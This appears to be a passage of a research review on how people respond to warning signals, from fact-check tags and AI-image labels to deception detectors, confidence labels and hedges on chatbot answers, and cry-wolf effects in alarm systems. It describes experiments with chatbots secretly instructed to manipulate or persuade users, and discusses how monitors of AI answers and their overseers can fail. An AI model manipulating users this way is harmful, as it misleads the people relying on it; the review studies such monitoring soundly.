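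These effects are tiny. On the four-point scale participants used, the rise for true headlines is less than 0.04 points, and even the tag itself lowered ratings of tagged headlines by only about 0.1 points. Many participants may not have noticed or understood the tag. Of those the researchers asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines, and about half answered that nobody had checked them yet.

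Participants probably gave too little weight to the missing tags. The tags were on half of the false headlines, which left 12 true and six false ones untagged. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, a reader who knew this should have raised her belief in a typical true headline from 0.53 to about 0.69. Belief actually rose by less than a tenth of that amount. Nobody had told participants how many headlines the fact-checkers had covered, so their caution was reasonable.

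Belief in the untagged false headlines rose about as much as belief in the true ones, so a missing tag didn't help people tell the two apart. Across all the headlines, however, the tags did help people distinguish true from false. Average belief in the 12 false headlines fell by about 0.012, because the tagged ones lost more belief than the untagged ones gained, and average belief in the true headlines rose by the same amount.

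Pennycook and colleagues calculate that if fewer than a third of false headlines are tagged, average belief in fake news will rise, because the untagged headlines will gain more belief in total than the tagged ones lose. The calculation assumes that the implied truth effect, the added belief in each untagged headline, stays the same size as coverage falls. They acknowledge that in their model the effect shrinks as readers expect less coverage. The danger is therefore greatest when fact-checkers cover few headlines but readers believe they cover many.

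### Adding "TRUE" stamps

The second experiment, in 2019, used much more noticeable marks. Pennycook and colleagues recruited 1,568 Americans who were willing to share political content on social media and asked which of 32 headlines, half of them true, they would consider sharing. Participants read that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no marks, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones. The last two rows below combine stamped and unstamped headlines in those proportions.

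| Headlines that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, both true and false unstamped headlines gained, and the false ones gained more. Having no stamp helped a true headline nearly as much as an explicit "TRUE" stamp did in the third group. In the "FALSE" group, 38.3% of people said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. This was a sensible guess, because if fact-checkers had covered 75% of the true headlines as well as 75% of the false ones, 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines would have passed a check.

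Adding the "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicts, and slightly reversed it. People became less willing to share unstamped headlines than they were when no headlines had stamps. That drop is desirable for false headlines but not for true ones that fact-checkers hadn't reached, where willingness to share fell from 40.9% to 35.2%.

Overall sharing of true headlines hardly fell, because three quarters of them had a stamp. With lower coverage it could fall a lot. If fact-checkers had verified only a tenth of the true headlines, and people had responded to stamped and unstamped headlines as they did in the experiment, overall sharing of true headlines would have been about 36%, which is lower than with no stamps. A missing stamp might discourage sharing less if people knew that stamps were rare, but the experiment tested only one level of coverage.

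The model doesn't explain the reversal, since under it an unchecked headline should be as believable as before. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Someone worried about looking foolish in front of friends has reason to prefer a headline with a "TRUE" stamp, even if she believes the unstamped one just as much. The experiment measured only willingness to share, so it can't show whether belief in unstamped true headlines fell.

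### Null and opposite results

Clayton and colleagues also tested for the effect and found nothing statistically significant. When other headlines carried tags, ratings of untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points with "Disputed" tags and 0.04 with "Rated false" tags, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings of true headlines rose by 0.06 and 0.03. The first Pennycook experiment found a similar rise of about 0.03 for untagged false headlines. Clayton and colleagues had only about 400 people in each group, and their 95% confidence interval for the "Disputed" tag runs from −0.07 to 0.11, which is compatible with no effect or with one several times as large as Pennycook's.

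An experiment with ratings of news sources produced the opposite result. Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023), in *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, showed 1,627 Americans 24 headlines. For two groups, half the headlines carried a rating of the source from one to five stars. The ratings came from professional fact-checkers in one group and from ordinary people in the other. These groups were less willing to share unrated false headlines than a group that saw no ratings, by 0.064 and 0.035 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Willingness to share unrated true headlines didn't change significantly.

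The model accounts for part of this. Stars appear on reliable and unreliable sources alike, so a missing rating doesn't suggest the source has passed a test, and there should be no implied truth effect. Something else must have lowered sharing of the unrated false headlines. Celadin and colleagues think the stars reminded people to consider accuracy. Consistent with this, the benefit for unrated headlines didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of rating, although the fact-checkers' ratings worked better on headlines that had ratings.

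Reminders of this kind probably don't explain the reversal in the Pennycook experiment. Thinking about accuracy should put people off false headlines more than true ones, but unstamped true headlines lost 5.7 percentage points and unstamped false ones lost 2.9.

### Labels on AI images

Many social media platforms now label images made with AI, but they inevitably miss some. People may also take the labels as a sign of whether the whole post is true, although a post can be true or false whether or not its image was made with AI.

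In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations in April 2025 with 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For another group, the researchers left the label off a third of the AI images and put it on a third of the human-made ones.

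Compared with people who saw no labels, the two groups with labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images. They were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, while their belief in true claims with human-made images didn't differ significantly. The missing labels therefore seem to have made false claims more believable, but not true ones. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a d′ of 0.41 compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels.

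Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may direct people's attention to the dangers of AI, so that they scrutinize ordinary photographs less carefully and accept false captions they would otherwise have questioned. This fits the pattern better than their other explanation, an implied truth effect, which on its own should also have raised belief in the true claims with human-made images.

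Participants relied on the labels even though many doubted that the labels were complete. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3% said they had the impression that some AI images lacked one. The question may have suggested this to them, but the result shows that asking people whether they trust a labeling system is a poor way to measure how much they depend on it. People who saw wrong labels also relied on them.

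Other experiments tested more directly whether unlabeled images seem more genuine. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts and asked whether the events pictured had really happened. Six of the pictures were AI-generated or altered with AI, and in two of the three groups, three of these six carried a label reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered ratings of the labeled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised ratings of unlabeled pictures by 0.019. The rise was 0.024 for authentic photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabeled AI pictures. This result is more favorable to accurate content than that of Höltervennhoff and colleagues, but the experiment was too small to establish that authentic pictures gained more than unlabeled AI ones.

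*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labeling only some of the AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic. By contrast, *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence that labeling some political images makes people more likely to think a human made the others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no sign that putting AI labels on some headlines changed how people judged the unlabeled ones.

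The conflicting results have several possible causes. An effect of one or two percent of the scale is easy to miss in a sample of a few hundred people. The effect also seems larger when the marks are conspicuous and people know what they mean, as in the second Pennycook experiment. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can decide that a camera took a picture without deciding that the caption is true.

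### When a detector scans every answer

Fact-checkers need hours or days for one story, but a detector can score every answer as the chatbot writes it. An unflagged answer has then passed a check, so readers have better grounds for believing it than they have for believing an untagged headline. If a detector scans a share k of answers, the odds that an unflagged answer is accurate should rise by a factor of

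(1 − kF) / (1 − kH),

where H is its hit rate and F its false-alarm rate. The table applies this to the earlier detector, which catches 80% of false answers and flags 4% of accurate ones, when 95% of all answers are accurate.

| Share of answers scanned | Factor | Belief in an unflagged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 95.4% |
| 50% | 1.63 | 96.9% |
| 100% | 4.80 | 98.9% |

The last row is the earlier case in which 912 of 922 unflagged answers were accurate. Instant scanning also removes a delay that worried Pennycook and colleagues. A leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story "Disputed" after fact-checkers had rejected it. During that time the story circulated untagged, perhaps gaining credibility from the tags on other stories.

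Readers can still overestimate how many answers the detector scans. Suppose the company scans only a tenth of answers to save money, but readers assume it scans all of them. They will expect about 11 of every 1,000 unflagged answers to be false, when the real number is about 46.

A detector can also scan every answer but look for only one kind of fault. In the earlier example, the deception detector left 9,448 of 10,000 answers unflagged, and 366 of those were inaccurate, mostly because of honest mistakes. The missing flag should raise the woman's belief in her dose only from 95% to about 96%. If she thinks the detector checks facts with the same error rates, her belief will rise to 98.9%, and she will expect about 100 of the 9,448 answers to be inaccurate. Pennycook and colleagues raise a similar concern about news, where tagging invented stories may make slanted stories that fact-checkers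 don't tag seem more credible. The equivalent for a chatbot is an unflagged reply that gives the correct 4 grams but omits the risk from her cold remedy.

Overrating the detector raises belief in accurate unflagged answers. The harm comes from the false answers the detector misses, because users stop checking them. Suppose the woman phones the pharmacist whenever she thinks the chance of a wrong dose is above 1%. With the fact-checking detector that catches 80% of false answers, an unflagged dose has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, so she should still phone. If she believes the detector catches 95%, she will put the chance at about 0.3% and take the tablets without calling.

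## How do people react to flags on individual AI answers?

Most experiments that flag individual AI answers test signals of uncertainty, such as "low confidence", rather than accusations of deception. This matters because "possibly deceptive" suggests a motive, unlike "low confidence".

No published experiment appears to have put a deception label on both accurate and inaccurate AI answers and measured belief in each. The closest ones test warnings about manipulation or persuasion but don't measure how people respond to accurate answers, which the experiments on uncertainty do measure.

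### Tags that name manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a deception flag. In the study, 488 people in the United States asked for advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and small tags appeared under the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Each tag labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the suspicious phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. The rest talked to the same chatbot without the notice, tags or explanations.

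Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought the harmful belief was. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards it, and those with DISARM moved 3.3. The interface also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which participants rated at 3.5 on a seven-point scale with DISARM and 5.0 without it. Ratings of how ethical the chatbot was were 0.85 standard deviations lower with DISARM, and ratings of how capable it was were 0.52 lower. People seem to have taken the tags mainly as information about the chatbot's motives, but also about its competence. If a false alarm had the same effect, it would make people doubt an honest chatbot's motives and competence as well as the flagged answer.

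Some of the doubt also spread to other AI systems. By the end of the study, after the researchers had told everyone about the hidden aim, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM.

None of the chatbots was honest, so the experiment can't show how the tags would affect people's reactions to good advice. False alarms were also unlikely, because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. A real detector would have to work from the conversation alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two researchers who labeled 100 replies by hand agreed only moderately with each other. A language model's labels barely matched theirs, with an agreement score between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is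 perfect.

The participants' messages suggest they would have had trouble recovering from a wrong tag. People using DISARM argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of their messages, but asked for sources or proof in only 1%. Arguing can expose advice that doesn't suit one's circumstances, but it wouldn't help the woman with the headache find out whether 4 grams is the right limit.

### Telling people that an AI wants to persuade them

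DISARM combined tags with a notice, a tutorial and a running summary, so the experiment can't show how much the tags contributed. A notice alone can have a large effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a general warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue.

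Without a warning, people moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

In the second experiment, one group read the general warning and also learned that their chatbot had been instructed to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with a given statement. The added message is close to a deception flag because it tells people that the chatbot has an aim other than informing them, although it covers a whole conversation rather than one answer. Together, the two messages reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The difference could easily be chance, but both estimates are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the more specific message.

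Orchinik and Rand did not measure whether the warnings also weakened accurate arguments. Their topics, such as housing policy and the minimum wage, mostly have reasonable arguments on both sides. Trust in generative AI fell by a nonsignificant 0.8 points out of 100, which they take as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. But trust ratings are a poor guide to how a warning affects belief. People can keep the same opinion of AI in general while giving less weight to a good argument from one chatbot, and the labels on the sycophantic chatbot lowered trust without reducing its influence.

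Some indirect evidence suggests that accurate arguments did lose influence. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals. The warning's effect didn't vary significantly across the 32 combinations of warning, topic and style of argument in the two experiments. If the warning had helped people pick out weak arguments, it should have weakened the emotional appeals more than the factual ones. However, the test could miss a difference between two particular combinations, and a chatbot told to use facts may still get them wrong.

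Some loss of influence would be justified even for accurate arguments. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side should expect it to leave out facts that favor the other. She has less reason to doubt a figure she can look up.

### Resisting an accusation

People don't always accept a verdict of deception. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge other people's accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. Half the accounts were lies. Each account came with a score from a fictitious AI lie detector, and participants rated the account on the same scale, from completely deceptive to completely truthful.

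Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the detector's scores averaged about 25 for statements it called deceptive and 75 for statements it called truthful. Participants' ratings were 19 points more trusting than the detector's for "deceptive" statements and 5 points less trusting for "truthful" ones, so they averaged roughly 44 and 70. When the detector called a statement deceptive, participants were only slightly more inclined to disbelieve it than to believe it.

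Participants knew how accurate their detector was supposed to be, so their ratings can be roughly compared with Bayes' rule. If we treat the ratings as probabilities and assume the detector was equally accurate on lies and truths, a "deceptive" verdict should have left belief in the statement at 11% with the 89% accurate detector and 46% with the 54% accurate one. The average ratings were about 42 and 47, respectively, so people gave roughly the right weight to the weak detector but far too little to the good one.

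Loconte and colleagues also report that people moved further from more confident verdicts, especially accusations. Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who always chose the midpoint would be 5 points from a score of 45 and 45 points from a score of 5. But that doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of honesty. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their ability to spot lies, presume others are honest, and dislike calling someone a liar. That dislike would matter less if the accused were a chatbot, and the same applies to the judges in the von Schenk experiment.

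### Low-confidence labels

The best evidence on accurate answers comes from studies of uncertainty signals. The largest experiment is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). Each of 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a correct or incorrect answer to a question about a houseplant, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The incorrect medical answer gave the usual starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, a mistake that few people without medical training would notice.

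Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence. Depending on the group, this was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.62 out of 5 for answers with a low-confidence signal and 3.77 for those with a high-confidence signal. They also averaged 3.62 for incorrect answers and 3.77 for correct ones, so the signal affected ratings as much as correctness did.

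Low-confidence signals lowered belief in accurate answers about as much as belief in inaccurate ones (there was no significant interaction between the signal and correctness). This is unsurprising if people couldn't tell which answers were correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people often can't with reasoning questions. When participants received no feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

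The labels had a small effect, less than 4% of the scale's range. Even that may overstate the harm of a low-confidence label, because the comparison is with answers labeled "high confidence" rather than unlabeled ones, and some of the gap could come from high-confidence labels raising belief.

In interviews, eight AI users differed in how they understood "confidence". Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer.

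After giving their ratings, participants in the main experiment learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust in the chatbot again. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell more after a wrong answer with a high-confidence signal than after a correct answer with a low-confidence one, and they suggest that cautious labels may be safer. But that difference mostly reflects whether the answer was correct, which limits what it shows about the labels. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. The change in trust differed by only about 0.15 points between high- and low-confidence signals. High-confidence signals had also raised trust beforehand, so it had further to fall.

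Needless doubt might instead reduce trust in the label, but the experiment didn't measure that trust. The participants also looked at a single static picture and gave opinions, and they didn't have to act on the answer. People might pay more attention to a label when they are about to take a drug, and less if they see labels every day.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

A chatbot's answer can also include an expression of doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four correct and four incorrect. Of those shown AI answers, one group saw no expressions of doubt. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone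 could search the web.

The table shows the estimated share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| What participants saw | AI answer correct | AI answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | About 92% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
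| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Neither group that saw hedges did worse overall on the correct AI answers than the group that saw none, but both did worse when a correct answer was hedged. Participants were nearly 12 percentage points less likely to get a question right when the correct AI answer carried an impersonal hedge than when it didn't, and about 3 points less likely when it carried a first-person hedge. Their slightly better results on unhedged correct answers, compared with the group that saw no hedges, offset this loss. That improvement resembles the implied truth effect, except that incorrect unhedged answers didn't become more persuasive. Kim and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory, and it is uncertain because it rests on only four correct AI answers.

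In this experiment, the hedges were worthwhile because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time and added impersonal hedges at random, every 100 hedges would lead to about 11 more mistakes on questions the chatbot got right and prevent fewer than one on questions it got wrong. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would do better.

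Checking probably kept people from losing trust in some accurate answers. First-person hedges raised the share of answers that people reported looking up on the web from 23% to 34%. Impersonal hedges made people spend about 23 seconds longer on a question.

A first-person hedge may also lead some people to feel less sure of a correct final answer. When the AI used one, people's confidence in its answer fell from 3.88 to 3.44 out of 5, and confidence in their own final answer fell from 4.42 to 4.26, though these figures combine correct and incorrect AI answers. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again than people who saw no hedges, but people who saw impersonal hedges were not.

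### Highlighted words and a plain disclaimer

A system can highlight the least certain words in an answer instead of marking the whole answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this on two difficult tasks with 400 people and kept 397 of them. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers analyzed only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees with the advice doesn't have to decide whether to follow it.

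There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Advice would improve the answer | Advice would not improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Correct reliance on AI | Over-reliance |
| Person keeps their own answer | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Relative LLM reliance is the share of helpful advice that people followed. Relative self-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that they rejected. The appropriate reliance ratio combines the two:

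ratio = share of helpful advice followed / share of unhelpful advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. The first task used logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools.

| Logic task | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
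| Disclaimer added | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

With highlighting, people followed unhelpful advice significantly less often. They also followed helpful advice less often, but that drop of 14 percentage points was not significant. It could still be real, because the comparison probably rests on only about 60 answers per group, and the data are consistent with anything from a 31-point drop to a 3-point rise. People became warier without getting much better at telling good advice from bad. The signal-detection measure of that ability, d′, rose only from about 0.26 to 0.36.

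This may be because the highlights gave little information about whether the advice was right. They marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, which can happen when the only uncertainty is between two ways of phrasing a true statement. People who saw highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

In the second task, people estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Here Bo and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

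weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 400, sees advice of 800 and changes her answer to 600 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Advice counted as helpful if it was closer to the true number than the person's own guess, even if it was still some way off. With highlighting, 93% of responses moved at least slightly towards helpful advice, compared with 91% without highlighting. In both groups, 80% moved more than halfway. The share of responses that almost completely adopted helpful advice was significantly lower with highlighting, at 30% compared with 47%.

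Later summaries sometimes make this sound worse. For example, Warren and colleagues write that highlighting made people more likely to reject correct AI responses, but in the logic task that effect was not statistically significant. In the bean task, the helpful advice wasn't necessarily correct, and most people who didn't copy it still moved their answers towards it.

The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and appeared under all advice, good or bad. In the logic task, it was the only change that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio. Bo and colleagues say it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance in this task, which is a little too strong because the share of helpful advice that people followed did not rise significantly (66% to 71%). They also made 36 comparisons with the control group without correcting for the number of tests. Eight fell below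 the usual significance threshold, and about two would be expected to by chance.

The disclaimer may have prompted people to reread the reasoning. A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer. People can't verify a bean count from a photograph of a jar, and the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio in that task. The warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues also worked on errors that people could find for themselves.

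### Comparing the results for accurate answers

| Study | Signal | Outcome measured | Result for accurate or helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Low rather than high confidence | Rated accuracy | Lower by about as much as for inaccurate answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Hedge at the start of the answer | Correct final answers | About 3 points lower with first-person hedges, 12 with impersonal ones |
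| Bo and colleagues | Highlighted uncertain words | Following advice | Logic: 14 points lower, not significant. Beans: near-complete adoption 17 points lower |
| Bo and colleagues | Disclaimer under all advice | Following advice | Logic: 5 points higher, not significant. Beans: no significant change |
| Smith and colleagues | Tags naming manipulation | Belief in a harmful claim | Not tested |
| Orchinik and Rand | Warning that the AI may want to persuade | Political attitudes | Not measured |

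In the first two experiments, the researchers assigned signals of doubt regardless of whether the answers were correct, so any drop in belief in accurate answers was erosion, as in the experiment by Danry and colleagues. These experiments show that people respond to signals of doubt, but not whether they would overreact to an informative one.

DISARM had a much larger effect than the low-confidence labels, but this doesn't show that accusations are more powerful than expressions of doubt. DISARM users saw repeated tags and explanations while talking with a chatbot that was manipulating them, while people in the confidence-label study looked at one screenshot. To measure the effect of the accusation itself, researchers would need to compare "possibly deceptive" and "low confidence" labels on the same accurate answers.

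## What do repeated false alarms do to users and overseers?

Most experiments on flagged answers last a single session, and many participants never find out which flags were wrong. Someone who works with a detector for months may often discover that a flag was wrong. People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*.

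In a briefing note on public hazard warnings, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. Repeated false alarms are more damaging, as people become less likely over time to act on warnings that are often false.

### Alarms and silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways people respond to an alarm system. Compliance means acting as if something is wrong when the alarm sounds. Reliance means acting as if all is well when the alarm is silent, a narrower meaning than reliance on an AI's advice. For example, a user who phones a pharmacist about a flagged dose is complying, and one who takes an unflagged dose without checking is relying on the alarm system.

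False alarms and misses should affect these responses differently. The table uses the invented detector that checks 100 bad answers and 900 good ones.

| Detector | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Original (45 false alarms, 20 misses) | 64% | 97.7% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 47% | 97.6% |
| Twice as many misses | 57% | 95.5% |

Doubling the false alarms makes a flag much weaker evidence that an answer is bad, but hardly changes the chance that an unflagged answer is bad. Doubling the misses nearly doubles that chance, from 2.3% to 4.5%. It also somewhat lowers the share of flagged answers that are bad, because the detector catches fewer bad answers. Someone who judges by these probabilities should therefore respond to extra false alarms mainly by acting on flags less often, and to extra misses mainly by checking unflagged answers more.

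### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to steady a drifting target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred in 40 of 80 short trials. Some students had no help, and others heard an automated voice that announced failures. One version of the voice made no mistakes, another caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a third gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had been right.

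| Automated help | Average time to report a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose system often missed failures still trusted its alarms. They responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect system. Students whose system gave many false alarms took far longer to respond, and they did worse than students with no help.

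The false alarms also affected behavior when the system was silent, which Meyer's distinction doesn't predict. The system that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. But they steered worse than students with the perfect system even while the voice was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. They suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so come to see the whole system as unreliable.

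The comparison was uneven, though, because the system with false alarms gave an alarm in 72 of 80 trials and the one with misses did so in only eight. When an alarm comes in nine trials out of ten, looking at the gauge early may be sensible preparation. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students responded more slowly, when preparation should have made them faster. The system also raised a false alarm in 80% of the normal trials, whereas AI detectors typically flag 1% to 10% of good items in published tests.

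The students also learned of every false alarm at the end of the trial, but the woman with the headache would have to check the dose to find out whether a warning was false.

### Responding to some alarms and ignoring others

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

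Matching the odds in this way is usually a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share p of alarms is true and she responds to a random share p of them, she makes the right choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If 75% of alarms are true and a user responds to a random 75% of them, she is right 62.5% of the time. She would be right 75% of the time if she responded to every alarm. If only 25% of alarms are true, she would also be right 75% of the time by ignoring them all. These comparisons treat ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one as equally bad.

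A group's average response rate can also look like matching when few of its members are matching. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty products. The alarm caught 80% of faults and sounded for 40% of good products. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When 10% were true, students responded to about 16% of them on average, which looks like matching. But by the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 students were either responding to at least 90% of alarms or ignoring at least 90%. Where no more than half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored almost all of them.

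If each overseer on a team checks half of the flags, a second reviewer can catch some of the ones the first skipped. But if half of the team ignores every flag, flagged answers sent to those people go unchecked.

Those students had no way to check an alarm. When Manzey and colleagues let other students look at the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but giving the students another task changed how they responded. An overseer with reliable references and enough time is like the students who could check. But all of these students learned the alarm's true error rates beforehand, through practice and then from a table, and few people who see a deception flag will know its error rates.

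### Air traffic control

Conflict alerts warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

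Air traffic controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge most alerts for themselves, like the students who could check the plant's data. Someone overseeing an AI has this advantage only if they have read the answer and know the subject before the warning appears.

With only five facilities, the study could have missed a modest effect, and other differences between the facilities could have hidden one. Many alarm systems also produce a much higher share of false or nuisance alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, by Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), estimates that 62% of en route conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. The estimate is based partly on whether controllers responded, so it could count some ignored true alerts as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic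 false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. Controllers who cope well when half of their alerts are true might not cope well when almost all are false.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, but they can override the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of such systems, cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. The median was 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

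But a high override rate may be appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians may have good reasons to override an alert, such as a duplicate message or a known exception. In one hospital in the drug-safety review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of these later turned out to be clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode only those alerts would have a 92% override rate without making a mistake. To find out whether alerts have lost their effect, researchers need to know how many of the other 8% clinicians overrode.

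The number of alerts may matter as well as their accuracy. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, by Slight and colleagues, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study was a snapshot and relied partly on self-reports, so busier or more complicated wards could explain some of the difference.

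Clinicians sometimes override more specific alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The warnings appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, and the rate didn't rise noticeably between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients previously prescribed such a drug but only about 4% for other patients. These clinicians were clearly not dismissing every alert out of habit, but we can't tell from these figures whether their overrides were correct.

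### When raters follow the AI's verdict

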